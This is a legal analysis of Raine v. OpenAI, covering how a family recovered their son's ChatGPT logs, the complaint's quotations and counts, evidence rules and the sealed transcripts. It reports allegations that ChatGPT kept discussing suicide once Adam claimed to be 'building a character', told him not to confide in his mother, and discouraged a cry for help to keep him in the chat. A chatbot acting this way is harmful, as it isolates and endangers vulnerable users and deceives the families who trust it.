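# ChatGPT conversation logs as evidence in Raine v. OpenAI, and the privacy of users' chats in court

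## How Adam Raine's parents obtained his chat history

*Raine v. OpenAI* is a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, in San Francisco Superior Court on 26 August 2025. They built the case on months of their son's conversations with the chatbot, which they found on his phone after he died. OpenAI disputes what those conversations show and filed fuller transcripts under seal, so the court received them but the public did not. In December 2025 the company said the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed and the court would decide what becomes public.

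A civil suit begins with a complaint, which states the plaintiffs' allegations, and the defendant formally responds with an answer. The Raines' *Complaint* (2025) names three OpenAI companies, the chief executive Sam Altman, and employees and investors whose names the Raines do not yet know. It brings seven claims. Two are for strict product liability, which makes a maker liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. One of these concerns ChatGPT's design, and the other concerns a failure to warn of its dangers. Two negligence claims cover the same faults but require carelessness. A fifth claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law. The wrongful death claim is for the parents' own loss, and the survival action covers claims that Adam could have brought had he lived. The parents want damages and a court order requiring safeguards for minors.

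In October 2025 Adam's parents filed a *First Amended Complaint* that kept the same seven claims but accused OpenAI of more serious misconduct. They now allege that the company deliberately loosened its rules for conversations about suicide, first in May 2024 and again in February 2025, two months before Adam died.

Other families have since sued OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the number of coordinated suits against the company at 33 on 1 December 2026, all before Judge Ethan Schulman of the same court. A central question in these suits is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would put it outside product liability law.

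### What a chat log holds, and where the copies are

A chat log records a user's messages and uploads and the chatbot's replies, with timestamps. Adam's log covers a little over seven months. It includes geometry questions, driving rules and photographs, as well as the exchanges about suicide that his parents quote.

ChatGPT saves conversations to the user's account, and the phone app lists them by title. Anyone holding an unlocked phone with the app signed in can read the history, which also appears on any other device signed in to the account. A signed-in user can also export the history as a file. According to ConductAtlas, a site that summarises companies' terms, the account settings let users export chat history and account data without a formal request. OpenAI also has the conversations on its own servers, along with data the user never sees. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software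 gave every message and image a moderation score, a classifier's estimate of how likely the item is to contain a category of content such as self-harm.

A family with an unlocked phone or a password can read and copy the chats without asking anyone. To get the internal records on OpenAI's servers, the family needs the company's cooperation or a court's help.

### The search of the phone

The fullest first-hand account of how Adam's parents found his chats is Matthew Raine's written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), given to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 September 2025. The parents had not known that Adam was suicidal, and at first they were unsure whether his death was a mistake. They got into his phone about a week later, though he does not explain how they unlocked it. They expected to find trouble on social media or bullying in his text messages. They did not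 suspect ChatGPT because they believed it was a study tool.

He had described the search in much the same way to NBC News in August. Fox News (2025) quotes him from that interview as saying they thought they were looking for Snapchat, internet searches or "some weird cult". Kashmir Hill, drawing on legal papers, reported in the New York Times that he searched Adam's iPhone, saw the app's list of past conversations, noticed one whose title pointed to the subject, and started reading. The AI Incident Database reproduces her report.

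The reading took ten days. NBC News reported that he and Maria printed more than 3,000 pages of chats dating from 1 September 2024 to the day of Adam's death, an average of more than thirteen pages a day. (The Independent, retelling the NBC interview, says both parents read for the ten days.) The complaint ran to nearly 40 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a 'dark and hopeless place'* (2025), and a good part of it is about OpenAI rather than the chats. Readers of the complaint therefore saw only a small part of the log, chosen by the family's lawyers.

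OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats that need more context, but it did not call them inauthentic there. An OpenAI spokesperson had also confirmed to NBC reporters that the logs were accurate, according to a catalogue entry on their report, Yang, Jarrett and Gallagher's *The family of teenager who died by suicide* (2025).

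Matthew Raine's testimony does not make clear whether the lawyers worked from the phone, the account or an export. The Raines quoted the chats at length on the day they filed their complaint. They cannot have got those passages from OpenAI through discovery, because the stage of a suit in which each side can require the other to hand over evidence comes after the complaint.

My best reading of the rest would be an export, if the lawyers' arithmetic is a guide.

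In the amended complaint, Adam's parents give times to the minute, count words across the whole log and average his daily hours of use. This would be much faster to do with a digital file than on paper. They also cite moderation scores, but these could have been produced without OpenAI's server records. OpenAI offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so anyone with the text of the chats could have run it through the classifier.

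### A family's right to a dead user's chats

The Raines could read the chats without OpenAI's permission because they had Adam's phone. A family locked out of the device needs a legal way to get the chats, and the right to sue over a death does not by itself give them a right to the dead person's account.

The Raines are suing both in their own names and as Adam's successors in interest, California's term for people who may bring a dead person's legal claims. Section 377.32 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure requires a successor in interest to file a sworn declaration setting out the death and the basis for taking over the claim. In August 2025 the parents said they would file theirs shortly, and in the amended complaint they state that they have met the requirement. As successors in interest, they can pursue Adam's own claims, known as a survival action, and use discovery to demand evidence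 from OpenAI. That status does not by itself require the company to give them access to his account before they sue.

Access to a dead person's accounts comes under a different law, California's version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, in the state's Probate Code. It governs requests from whoever administers the estate. The user's own instructions come first, whether left in a tool the company provides or in a will. Without the user's consent or a court order, the company does not have to hand over the content of the user's electronic communications. The administrator can normally get only a catalogue of those communications, roughly who wrote to whom and when, and the user's other digital assets.

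Legislators had email and social media in mind, and it is unclear whether a conversation with a chatbot counts as a communication. If it does, consent would be the main difficulty for a family like the Raines, because a 16-year-old in California generally cannot make a will and few teenagers leave instructions about their accounts. The gap extends beyond California. *Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI* (2025) finds that most privacy and AI laws do not apply to dead people's data, and that companies deal with such data mainly at the account level.

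OpenAI's usual procedures for requesting data suit living users better than bereaved parents. Users must verify their identity, and an agent requesting data for them needs signed written permission, which a dead user cannot give. OpenAI received 1,633,986 requests for access to data worldwide in 2024 and denied 534, listing failure to verify the account as one possible reason. These figures do not separate out requests about dead users, so they do not show how often families' requests are denied. OpenAI (2025) requires police and other authorities to provide a subpoena, court order, search warrant or similar legal process, and their request must identify the account unambiguously and state the period it covers.

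### The Soelberg chats

First County Bank, the executor of Suzanne Adams's estate, had to sue without a full log of her son's ChatGPT conversations. Fortune (2025) reported that in early August 2025 her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former technology worker, killed Adams, who was 83, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. On 11 December the bank sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court. Jay Edelson, who also represents the Raines, is one of its lawyers. The bank alleges that ChatGPT fed Soelberg's paranoid delusions over several months and helped direct them at his mother.

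The complaint's evidence came from what Soelberg had made public. Courthouse News Service's *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) quotes a passage of the complaint that relies on "conversations posted to social media", and Edelson spoke of what the chat logs "promise to document", which suggests that the lawyer had not yet seen them all. Fortune reported that the public chats include no specific talk of killing. The last conversations before the deaths therefore matter a great deal, because they could show whether the delusions were linked to the killing. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft, Sam Altman sued for wrongful death in murder-suicide case* (2025), the estate alleges that OpenAI refuses to provide the full logs. In a statement to Courthouse News, OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking, promised to review the filings and described work on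 recognising distress, but did not address the allegation about the logs.

OpenAI could have reasons other than concealment for such a refusal. Adams was not the user, and laws on digital assets give rights to the user's estate, not to the estate of someone the user killed. Soelberg's chats are also sensitive records about a mentally ill man, which gives OpenAI a privacy reason not to release them on request. The estate has a better complaint about unequal access to the evidence, because OpenAI holds the final chats while it prepares its defence, and the estate had to draft its allegations without them.

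Soelberg's own estate, which has the more natural claim to his account, filed a separate federal suit, *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, on 29 December 2025. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss the suit or pause it in favour of the state case. He refused on 13 April 2026, partly because the state case centres on the killing of Adams and the federal one on Soelberg's suicide, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The article doesn't mention any release of the disputed chats, and no later public disclosure has come to light. OpenAI may have handed the chats over in discovery, which usually happens out of public view.

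### Whether ChatGPT's role would have stayed hidden

The Raines allege in their amended complaint that OpenAI's role in Adam's death "would have remained hidden forever" if they had not searched his devices. Matthew Raine told the Senate, "We only found out by chance."

In written answers to senators' questions, Adam's father, Matthew Raine, said he believed that OpenAI's systems were flagging Adam's chats for self-harm, and that the company never contacted the parents. The flagging is an allegation, and a high classifier score would not mean that an employee had read the chat. But not contacting the family is consistent with the practice OpenAI described. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, a summary of an Ars Technica article, reports that the company said it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.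 OpenAI was still planning parental controls at the time.

Legal process would not have turned up the chats unless someone first suspected that ChatGPT was involved, and Adam's parents thought he used it for homework. Police must identify an account before OpenAI will produce its contents, and a family must have enough facts to write a complaint before discovery can begin.

"Forever" is harder to defend, because the log was also in Adam's account and on OpenAI's servers and would have survived the loss of his phone. A laptop still signed in to the account could have led his parents to the same conversations months later. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in Lebanon in April 2026, waited longer for information. Lebanese security forces began investigating his devices, and the family heard nothing for three months, The San Francisco Focal reported. His father eventually reached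 American lawyers, and the father's suit is now one of the 33 in San Francisco.

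## What the complaint draws from the logs

Adam's parents quote dated exchanges from his chat log to show how the conversations changed between September 2024 and his death. They also count words, hours and moderation scores to argue that OpenAI knew he was in danger. The quotations are the stronger part of their case, because the complaint gives no method for the counts and the moderation scores probably did not come from OpenAI's records.

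### From homework to the last night

The *First Amended Complaint* presents the chats in date order, under headings that call ChatGPT first a "Homework Helper", then a "Confidant" and finally a "Suicide Coach". The first chats are about geometry, chemistry and Spanish verbs, and later ones are about college admissions. In late autumn Adam writes that he feels lonely and anxious, and the chatbot offers to explore the feeling with him. In December he writes that he finds the possibility of suicide calming. From 10 March 2025 the quoted exchanges are only a few days apart. They cover four alleged suicide attempts by 4 April and end a few hours before his death on 11 April.

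Thirty of the narrative's 42 paragraphs cover those last 33 days, which make up about a seventh of the period. The emphasis is reasonable because the most alarming exchanges took place then. But the narrative has no dated quotation between December and 10 March, which matters for an argument the Raines make about February.

The lawyers also chose what to quote within each exchange. They mostly summarise the replies in which ChatGPT urged Adam to get help. One paragraph lists several of his most explicit messages, without dates, and describes the replies as "gentle suggestions to reach out for help". OpenAI counts more than 100 such suggestions, but the number is in dispute. The opening summary ends its quotation of a reply from Adam's last night with a full stop, but the fuller quotation later in the complaint continues with a qualification.

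Loreben Tuquero (2025), a reporter for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, saw portions of the transcripts and found that one of the best-known passages came from a 384-word reply, of which the Raines quote 39 words. In the passage, the chatbot tells Adam that his brother knows only the version of Adam that he lets him see, and calls itself "still your friend". Adam had just written that his brother was friends only with "what I show him", so the chatbot was partly repeating his own thought. The exchange fits the allegation that ChatGPT validated whatever he wrote, but it fits less well with the allegation that the chatbot itself set out to separate him from his family.

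The complaint also gives conflicting dates for the exchange about a suicide note. The opening summary puts it five days before Adam's death, and the detailed narrative puts it on 10 April, the day before. The discrepancy matters because the complaint's argument is built on escalation, but the log's timestamps should settle it easily.

### What the passages have to prove

The homework passages support the failure-to-warn claims. If ChatGPT looked like a study aid, the Raines had no reason to monitor their son's use of it, and they argue that a proper warning would have led them to do so.

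The Raines base their design claims on exchanges in which they say ChatGPT's safeguards failed. California treats a product's design as defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The Raines allege that on 21 March ChatGPT at first resisted a question about suicide and gave crisis resources, then answered once Adam wrote that he was "building a character". They contrast this with another exchange from his account, in which ChatGPT refused to make an image of a public figure because of its content policy. They use the refusal to argue that OpenAI could build a firm block when it wanted one. For their Unfair Competition Law claim, they cite ChatGPT's therapy-like replies to argue that OpenAI was in effect practising psychology without a licence.

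Causation is harder to prove. The Raines must show that the defects were a substantial factor in Adam's death. They rely mainly on the chats from his last night and on the alleged match between ChatGPT's answers and the way he died. On 27 March, the chatbot also told Adam it was wise, for now, not to open up to his mother about his pain, which bears on whether someone could have stepped in. But the lawyers also quote Adam writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They need that message to explain ChatGPT's reply to it, but OpenAI can use it to argue that he was at risk before he used ChatGPT.

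The amended complaint repeats the original *Complaint*'s account of Adam's first months word for word. It adds a second reading of some later replies, which the lawyers now match to a three-step pattern (acknowledge the emotion, reassure, keep the conversation going) that they find in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

The complaint quotes the final exchange in two parts. In the narrative, the quotation stops after ChatGPT tells Adam that he wants to die because he is tired of being strong. Sixty-four paragraphs later, the lawyers quote what came next, a plea to "just talk" before he did anything final. They present the plea as proof that ChatGPT put engagement first, but a jury could also see it as a clumsy attempt to delay him.

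### The counts

The main figures are in paragraphs 73 to 77 of the amended complaint. The Raines allege that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, about six times as often. They allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. Of these, 181 (48%) scored above 50% confidence and 23 (6%) above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. By March, Adam was averaging 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT.

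The six-to-one ratio is the figure I would trust least as a measure of harm.

A count of the word "suicide" doesn't distinguish warnings from encouragement. The American crisis line is called the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, so every referral that gives its full name adds to ChatGPT's total. Chatbot replies also tend to be much longer than the messages they answer. A rate per thousand words would correct for length, but someone would still have to read and sort the replies.

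The scores are weak in a different way, because a classifier produced them and no person judged what the writer meant. More than half of the flagged messages, 196 of 377, scored 50% or lower, so the threshold for a flag must have been fairly low. The Raines cite OpenAI's documentation for an accuracy of "up to 99.8%", but accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier that looks for something rare. If one message in a thousand concerned self-harm, a classifier that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time.

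The Raines say the last photograph Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. That score is good evidence for their argument that the safeguard failed, but it doesn't support their argument that OpenAI's classifier recognised the danger that night.

The complaint's daily totals are mostly consistent. According to one paragraph, Adam sent over 300 messages in a single day; according to another, he and ChatGPT exchanged more than 650 a day. If ChatGPT answered each message once, 325 messages from Adam would make 650 in all. A third paragraph gives "more than 300" *chats* a day by April, which seems to mean messages. The wording leaves unclear whether 300 was typical or a peak. The hours of use are also an estimate, because timestamps show when messages were sent, and the analyst has to decide how long a gap ends a session.

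### Who ran the moderation scores

The evidence suggests that the Raines' figures did not come from OpenAI's servers scoring Adam's messages as he sent them and keeping the results. The Raines introduce the figures as "what OpenAI's own systems recorded", which, taken literally, means that they did.

Tech Policy Press published the same counts in its August 2025 breakdown of the original lawsuit, before the Raines could have obtained OpenAI's internal records through discovery. For the 0% score, the Raines cite OpenAI's Moderation API, the classifier that outside developers can use. They write that analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which means they do not allege that OpenAI ran it on Adam's chats. According to the Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*, the parents' lawyers had his account data and shared it with the Washington Post.

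So someone on the plaintiffs' side most likely ran the public tool on the recovered chats after Adam died. This is an inference, since the complaint names neither the analyst nor the date. The Center for Humane Technology's *Key Takeaways* (2025), written by an expert consultant on the case, repeats a tenfold rise in flags without explaining the calculation. The scores could also have come from an account export that already contained them, though the Raines do not describe such an export.

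If the inference is right, the 377 flags show what OpenAI's technology could have detected, but not that any flag existed while Adam was alive. OpenAI may also have used a different version of the classifier, or different thresholds, inside ChatGPT. The company's server records would settle these questions, and the plaintiffs can seek them through discovery.

Evidence of what the classifier could detect helps the design claims, because it suggests that a safer product was feasible. It also helps the negligence claim, where it is enough that OpenAI should have known of the risk. For punitive damages, section 3294 of California's Civil Code would require the Raines to prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and to tie it to an officer, director or managing agent. A score that no employee saw would do little to meet that standard, even if the servers recorded it at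 the time. Tuquero reports that OpenAI sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers but does not do the same for users at risk of suicide. That makes it less likely that anyone at the company read Adam's chats, but it also gives the Raines a better argument, that OpenAI chose not to review such conversations.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has already argued in another case, in Florida federal court, that it could not have known what a user who carried out a mass shooting was planning.

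Public accounts have tended to treat the flagging as established, as Matthew Raine did before the Senate. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* said the complaint claimed that OpenAI's monitoring system had flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide, which confuses the count of mentions with the flags. The two are easy to confuse because the complaint lists both under "OpenAI's systems tracked".

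A less prominent allegation may be better evidence of what OpenAI knew. The Raines say that ChatGPT's memory feature, which saves details about a user for later conversations, had recorded that Adam was 16 and that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". If the saved entries confirm this, OpenAI's product was storing those facts while he was alive, and proving it would not require rerunning a classifier.

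### The February rule change

The Raines also use the counts to blame OpenAI's revision of the Model Spec on 12 February 2025, which moved suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking "extra care in risky situations". They allege that Adam's use "skyrocketed" after the change. *News Alert* (2025), the plaintiffs' summary of the amended complaint, gives the monthly figures. The last column here is the product of those figures.

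| 2025 | Chats a day | Share with self-harm language | Implied number a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | a "few dozen" | 1.6% | fewer than 1 |
| March | 200 | 11% | 22 |
| April | 300 | 17% | 51 |

In the amended complaint, the Raines describe "a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language". The table shows that the *share* of such messages rose about tenfold, while their number rose far more because Adam was also using ChatGPT much more. These figures are also hard to reconcile with the moderation flags. At 51 a day, the first eleven days of April would produce about 560 messages with self-harm language, more than the 377 flags in the whole log. Either the measure of self-harm language is much broader than the classifier, or a day with 300 chats was unusually busy.

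There is no figure for February, so comparing January with March cannot show whether the rise began before February 12, soon after it, or weeks later. The quotations also have a gap over this period. The comparison for hours is even less precise because it runs from December to March.

Other parts of the complaint weaken the inference further. The Raines allege that ChatGPT was already discussing suicide methods with Adam by January. The instruction not to "change or quit the conversation" dates from May 2024, before he became a regular user. *News Alert* describes the February revision as downgrading the ban on encouraging self-harm, but the lawyers acknowledge in the amended complaint that under the revised rules ChatGPT still "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

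The rule change may have made things worse, but a teenager whose illness was deepening might also have turned to the chatbot more and written about suicide more regardless of the rules. Both explanations could be true. To separate them, it would help to know the date on which OpenAI actually changed the model's behaviour, the daily counts for the weeks around 12 February, and the figures for other users over the same weeks. The Raines can produce the daily counts from the log they have, and OpenAI holds the other information.

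### Getting the logs admitted as evidence

A complaint is not evidence, so at trial the Raines would have to get the log itself admitted under California's Evidence Code. They would first have to authenticate it, or show that it is what they say it is. This requires only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine. The parents can testify about finding the chats on the phone, and the messages contain details that few people besides Adam would have known. California law also presumes that a printout accurately represents the computer data behind it, unless the other side produces evidence that it doesn't. OpenAI has its own copy, and its spokesperson confirmed the logs' accuracy to NBC, so a serious fight over authenticity seems unlikely. But for the moderation scores, someone would have to testify about which classifier produced them, when, and from what text.

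Adam's messages also face the hearsay rule, which generally excludes an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The Raines can avoid the rule for many of the messages by offering them only to show what he had told ChatGPT. Section 1250 of California's Evidence Code makes an exception for messages about how he felt or what he intended at the time, but not for a statement of memory offered to prove the event remembered. The Raines could therefore use his message that he had just made another attempt to show what ChatGPT had received, but to prove the attempt itself they would need a different exception or other evidence, such as his photographs.

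OpenAI could get some of the same material admitted more easily. Section 1227 exempts a dead person's statements from the hearsay rule when a defendant offers them against the plaintiffs in a wrongful death case. OpenAI could use it to show the jury Adam's message about being suicidal since childhood in defending against the parents' own wrongful death claim.

Whether ChatGPT's replies are hearsay is unsettled. California's Evidence Code defines a statement as something a *person* expresses, and in *People v. Goldsmith* (2014) the California Supreme Court held that images and data that a red-light camera generated automatically were not hearsay. A chatbot is also a machine, but it writes sentences that assert things, so a court could find the comparison with a camera too simple. The Raines might instead argue that the replies are OpenAI's own statements, which the company would surely dispute.

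The Raines offer most of ChatGPT's replies as evidence of how the product behaved, so it will not matter whether those replies are true. But they cite lines like "I know what you're asking" as proof that ChatGPT recognised Adam's intent. That use depends on the sentence being true, and a language model can produce those words whether or not anything in the system had identified a suicidal user. Even if a judge lets the jury read the line, the two sides will probably need experts to argue over what it proves.

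## OpenAI's sealed transcripts and the dispute over context

OpenAI answered the Raines' suit on 25 November 2025 and filed Adam's chat transcripts under seal with its answer. The company denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says his parents' lawyers quoted the chats selectively. Some of the context OpenAI wants to add is already in the parents' complaint, but the rest depends on the sealed transcripts.

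### What OpenAI says the full history shows

OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). The company also says that he had shown several serious risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, he told the chatbot in his last weeks that people he trusted had ignored his repeated appeals. OpenAI says he also wrote that he had increased his dose of a medication, and that it had worsened his depression and made him suicidal. The company adds that he disguised his intentions to get past ChatGPT's safeguards.

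OpenAI concludes that a "full reading of his chat history" shows ChatGPT did not cause Adam's death, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). As a fallback, the company argues that if anything about ChatGPT did contribute, the blame lies with Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", which PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes from the Guardian. OpenAI's terms forbade users to bypass its protective measures and barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent.

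Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (TechCrunch, *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*). He also said OpenAI had no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life. That criticism is fair, because the company's public account mostly covers the years and weeks before that night.

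### How much the public record supports

Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are the easiest point to confirm, because the Raines quote him as saying they began at about age 11. The family does not dispute the referrals either. According to Kashmir Hill's New York Times report, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Matthew Raine saw help-line messages in the chats "again and again". The two sides disagree about how many referrals there were and how much they helped.

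A reply could also refer a user to help and then go on to do harm. A member of OpenAI's safety team told the New York Times that the company had trained ChatGPT to continue conversations about suicide while pointing users to help lines, because users found it jarring to be cut off. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* repeats this explanation. A reader therefore needs the rest of the reply and whatever ChatGPT wrote next to judge a referral.

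The ignored appeals, which OpenAI cites as evidence that people failed Adam, are harder to assess. Hill reports that Adam told ChatGPT he had tried, without words, to get his mother to notice an injury, and that she had not. This supports OpenAI's claim that he described such appeals, but it doesn't show that his mother saw the injury and ignored it. A depressed teenager may misjudge what other people have noticed. ChatGPT replied that the moment felt like confirmation of his worst fears, and added, "You're not invisible to me." His parents can cite that reply as evidence that ChatGPT deepened his sense that people had failed him.

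OpenAI has a financial reason to argue over context, because it could owe less if a jury put part of the blame on others, even if the jury also found the company at fault. A California jury can divide fault among several people, and under section 1431.2 of the state's Civil Code a defendant generally pays only its own share of damages for non-economic harm, such as the loss of a child's love and companionship.

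Nothing in the public record confirms or refutes the medication claim. Pharmacy and medical records would be better evidence than the chat log, because they would show what a doctor prescribed and when the dose changed. OpenAI can probably get these records, because California's privileges for medical and therapy records have exceptions for wrongful death suits that put the patient's condition at issue.

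The public record weakens OpenAI's charge of evasion more than its other charges. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* summarises the company's position as a claim that Adam intentionally worked around the safety filters. He did tell ChatGPT that he was "building a character". But the Raines allege that ChatGPT gave him the idea, and Hill reports that the chatbot had said it could provide information about suicide for "writing or world-building". If ChatGPT said this before Adam first used the pretext, he was accepting an exception that OpenAI's product had described to him.

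The order of those messages also matters legally. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a product liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that the pretext was unforeseeable when ChatGPT had suggested it. The pretext also does little to explain the last night, when, according to the complaint, ChatGPT told Adam that it knew what he was asking.

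OpenAI also relies on its rule that minors need a parent's consent to use ChatGPT. But the Raines allege that ChatGPT's memory had stored that Adam was 16, so the product may have kept responding to him while it held evidence that he needed consent.

### Prior risk and causation

ChatGPT can be a substantial factor in Adam's death without being the only cause, but not if he would have died in the same way without it. His history makes OpenAI's case on this point more plausible, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a defendant who injures an unusually vulnerable person is still responsible for the harm it causes.

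By his own account, Adam had also had suicidal thoughts for about five years before the attempts his parents describe in March and April 2025. The jury will want to know what changed that spring, and the Raines say it was ChatGPT. The medication may therefore matter more to OpenAI than his suicidal thoughts at 11, because a new dose in those months would be another explanation for the timing. A dose change long before or after the first attempt would help the company much less.

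OpenAI has another argument in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a California appeals court held that a suicide breaks the chain of causation from a defendant's negligence if the person understood the act and could have controlled it. The court treated intentional wrongdoing differently. Evidence about Adam's state of mind in his last hours could therefore matter as much as evidence about his childhood.

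The referrals can support either side's case. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT repeatedly offered Adam a way to get help and that he did not take it. But in each of the more than 100 referrals, ChatGPT also responded as if he might be in danger. A high count makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that the risk was undetectable, and may lead a jury to ask why ChatGPT kept answering him.

### Why 74 and "more than 100" can both be right

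On 27 December 2025 the Washington Post published *74 suicide warnings and 243 mentions of hanging*, using account data from the Raines' lawyers. The article's count of warnings is well below OpenAI's, but the two counts probably measure different things.

The 74 alerts in the Post's count gave Adam the national crisis line between December and April, according to Storyboard18's *Lawsuit says ChatGPT flagged suicide risk but repeatedly mentioned hanging*. OpenAI's total includes advice to turn to trusted people, and the company bases it on his chat history without giving a narrower period. A reply that told him to talk to a parent but gave no telephone number would be in OpenAI's total but not the Post's. OpenAI and the Post may also have counted replies with several suggestions differently. With the full log and a written set of rules, an analyst could reconcile the two counts in a few days.

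Hotline alerts averaged about one every two days from the start of December to Adam's death. Their dates would be more informative, since they would show whether the alerts increased as his messages became more frequent and explicit.

The second figure in the Post's headline is the number of times ChatGPT mentioned one method of suicide. Storyboard18 attributes this count to the family's lawyers, while the Free Press Journal describes an analysis of the data. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Adam raised the same method 42 times, so ChatGPT mentioned it almost six times as often.

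This ratio is better evidence than the six-to-one ratio for the word "suicide", because naming a crisis line doesn't inflate it. But the two ratios are nearly identical, which suggests that ChatGPT's longer replies may explain much of both. The total also includes refusals that name the method.

### One shortened reply

In late March, Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room that would reveal his plan, so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT asked him not to leave it out, then wrote, "Let's make this space the first place where someone actually sees you." The Raines' lawyers put an ellipsis between ChatGPT's request and that sentence. Press accounts such as eWeek's print the two as separate quotations, so readers can't tell that anything is missing.

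The lawyers read the reply as an instruction to keep Adam's plans secret from his family. On their reading, he had thought of a way to be rescued, and ChatGPT talked him out of it and offered itself instead. Putting dangerous objects out of reach is standard suicide prevention advice, so on a reading more favourable to OpenAI, ChatGPT might have been asking him to put the object away and tell someone directly.

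The accusation of secrecy would be much weaker if, in the missing text, ChatGPT urged Adam to go to a parent or call a crisis line. The lawyers' reading would be very hard to dispute if ChatGPT instead told him that his family would react badly, or suggested no one else he could turn to. Adam's next message would also show how he understood the advice.

The lawyers have the better reading of the words now public. Adam had said that he wanted someone to stop him, and the reply's closing sentence puts the chat ahead of the people who could have done so. If the omitted text contained a referral, the reply would be better, but it would still end with that sentence. Still, the lawyers chose where to cut, and Tuquero found that they quoted only a small part of another famous reply, which is a good reason to want the whole text.

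### The rule of completeness

At trial in California, once one side puts part of a conversation in evidence, section 356 of the Evidence Code lets the other side introduce the rest on the same subject, along with any separate conversation the jury needs to understand the first. The rule is meant to stop a party from creating a misleading impression with an extract, and it can let in passages that the hearsay rule would otherwise keep out.

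Under the rule, if the Raines read the two sentences from the March reply to a jury, OpenAI can read the words between them. If OpenAI presents a referral, the Raines can likewise show what ChatGPT wrote after giving the hotline number.

The rule's reach across seven months of chats is less clear. ChatGPT stores them as separate conversations, and a message about medication in one might not be on the same subject as a reply about secrecy in another. OpenAI could argue that the jury needs Adam's history to understand any of them. The Raines' own allegation that ChatGPT's memory carried details from one conversation to the next would support that argument, because it suggests that the chats were connected. Even so, the rule would not automatically admit all 3,000 pages. OpenAI would need to connect each addition to something the Raines had used, or find another ground for admitting it.

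The rule applies to evidence, so it did not require the Raines to quote whole conversations in their complaint. Plaintiffs normally choose the facts that support their claims, and OpenAI's charge of selective quotation is not by itself a legal defence. The charge is a reason to read the rest of the conversations, but the public cannot do so because they are sealed.

### The seal

OpenAI gave privacy as its reason for the seal. It said that mental health cases involve private information that needs sensitive handling in court, and that it had limited the sensitive evidence it cited publicly. OpenAI had accused the Raines of selecting from the log, but its own public account of the transcripts was also selective, and the seal kept anyone outside the case from checking it. TechCrunch reported that it was unable to view the excerpts that OpenAI said supplied the missing context.

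A party in California cannot seal a court record on its own authority. Under rule 2.551 of the California Rules of Court it needs a judge's order, and the agreement of both sides is not enough. Rule 2.550 allows the order only if the judge finds all of the following:

- an overriding interest outweighs the public's right of access and supports sealing the record
- openness would probably harm that interest
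- the proposed seal is narrow
- no less restrictive measure would work

OpenAI would struggle to meet that test for the whole log on privacy grounds. A person's right to privacy generally ends at death in California, and the relatives whose feelings the seal might protect want most of the material unsealed. In its update of 17 December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the Raines had "elected to keep only a select portion" under seal. That wording fits a procedure in rule 2.551, under which one party files material provisionally and the party with the confidentiality interest must then ask the judge to seal it. If the parties used that procedure, OpenAI may never have asked for a permanent seal over everything.

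The case for sealing some passages is stronger, because the log may contain private facts about Adam's siblings and friends, and details about suicide methods could endanger readers. A judge could redact those passages and leave the referrals, the disputed replies and most of the surrounding conversation open to the public.

No ruling on the seal is publicly known. The Post's analysis let outsiders partly check OpenAI's claims, but it used data from one side's lawyers. Unsealing the court's copy of the transcripts would let reporters and researchers check the Raines' quotations and OpenAI's summary against the same text.

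### The request for the memorial's guest list

OpenAI also looked for context outside the chats. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that the company had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial, and for photographs, videos and eulogies. The family's lawyers called the request "intentional harassment" and expected OpenAI to use the names to subpoena Adam's friends and relatives.

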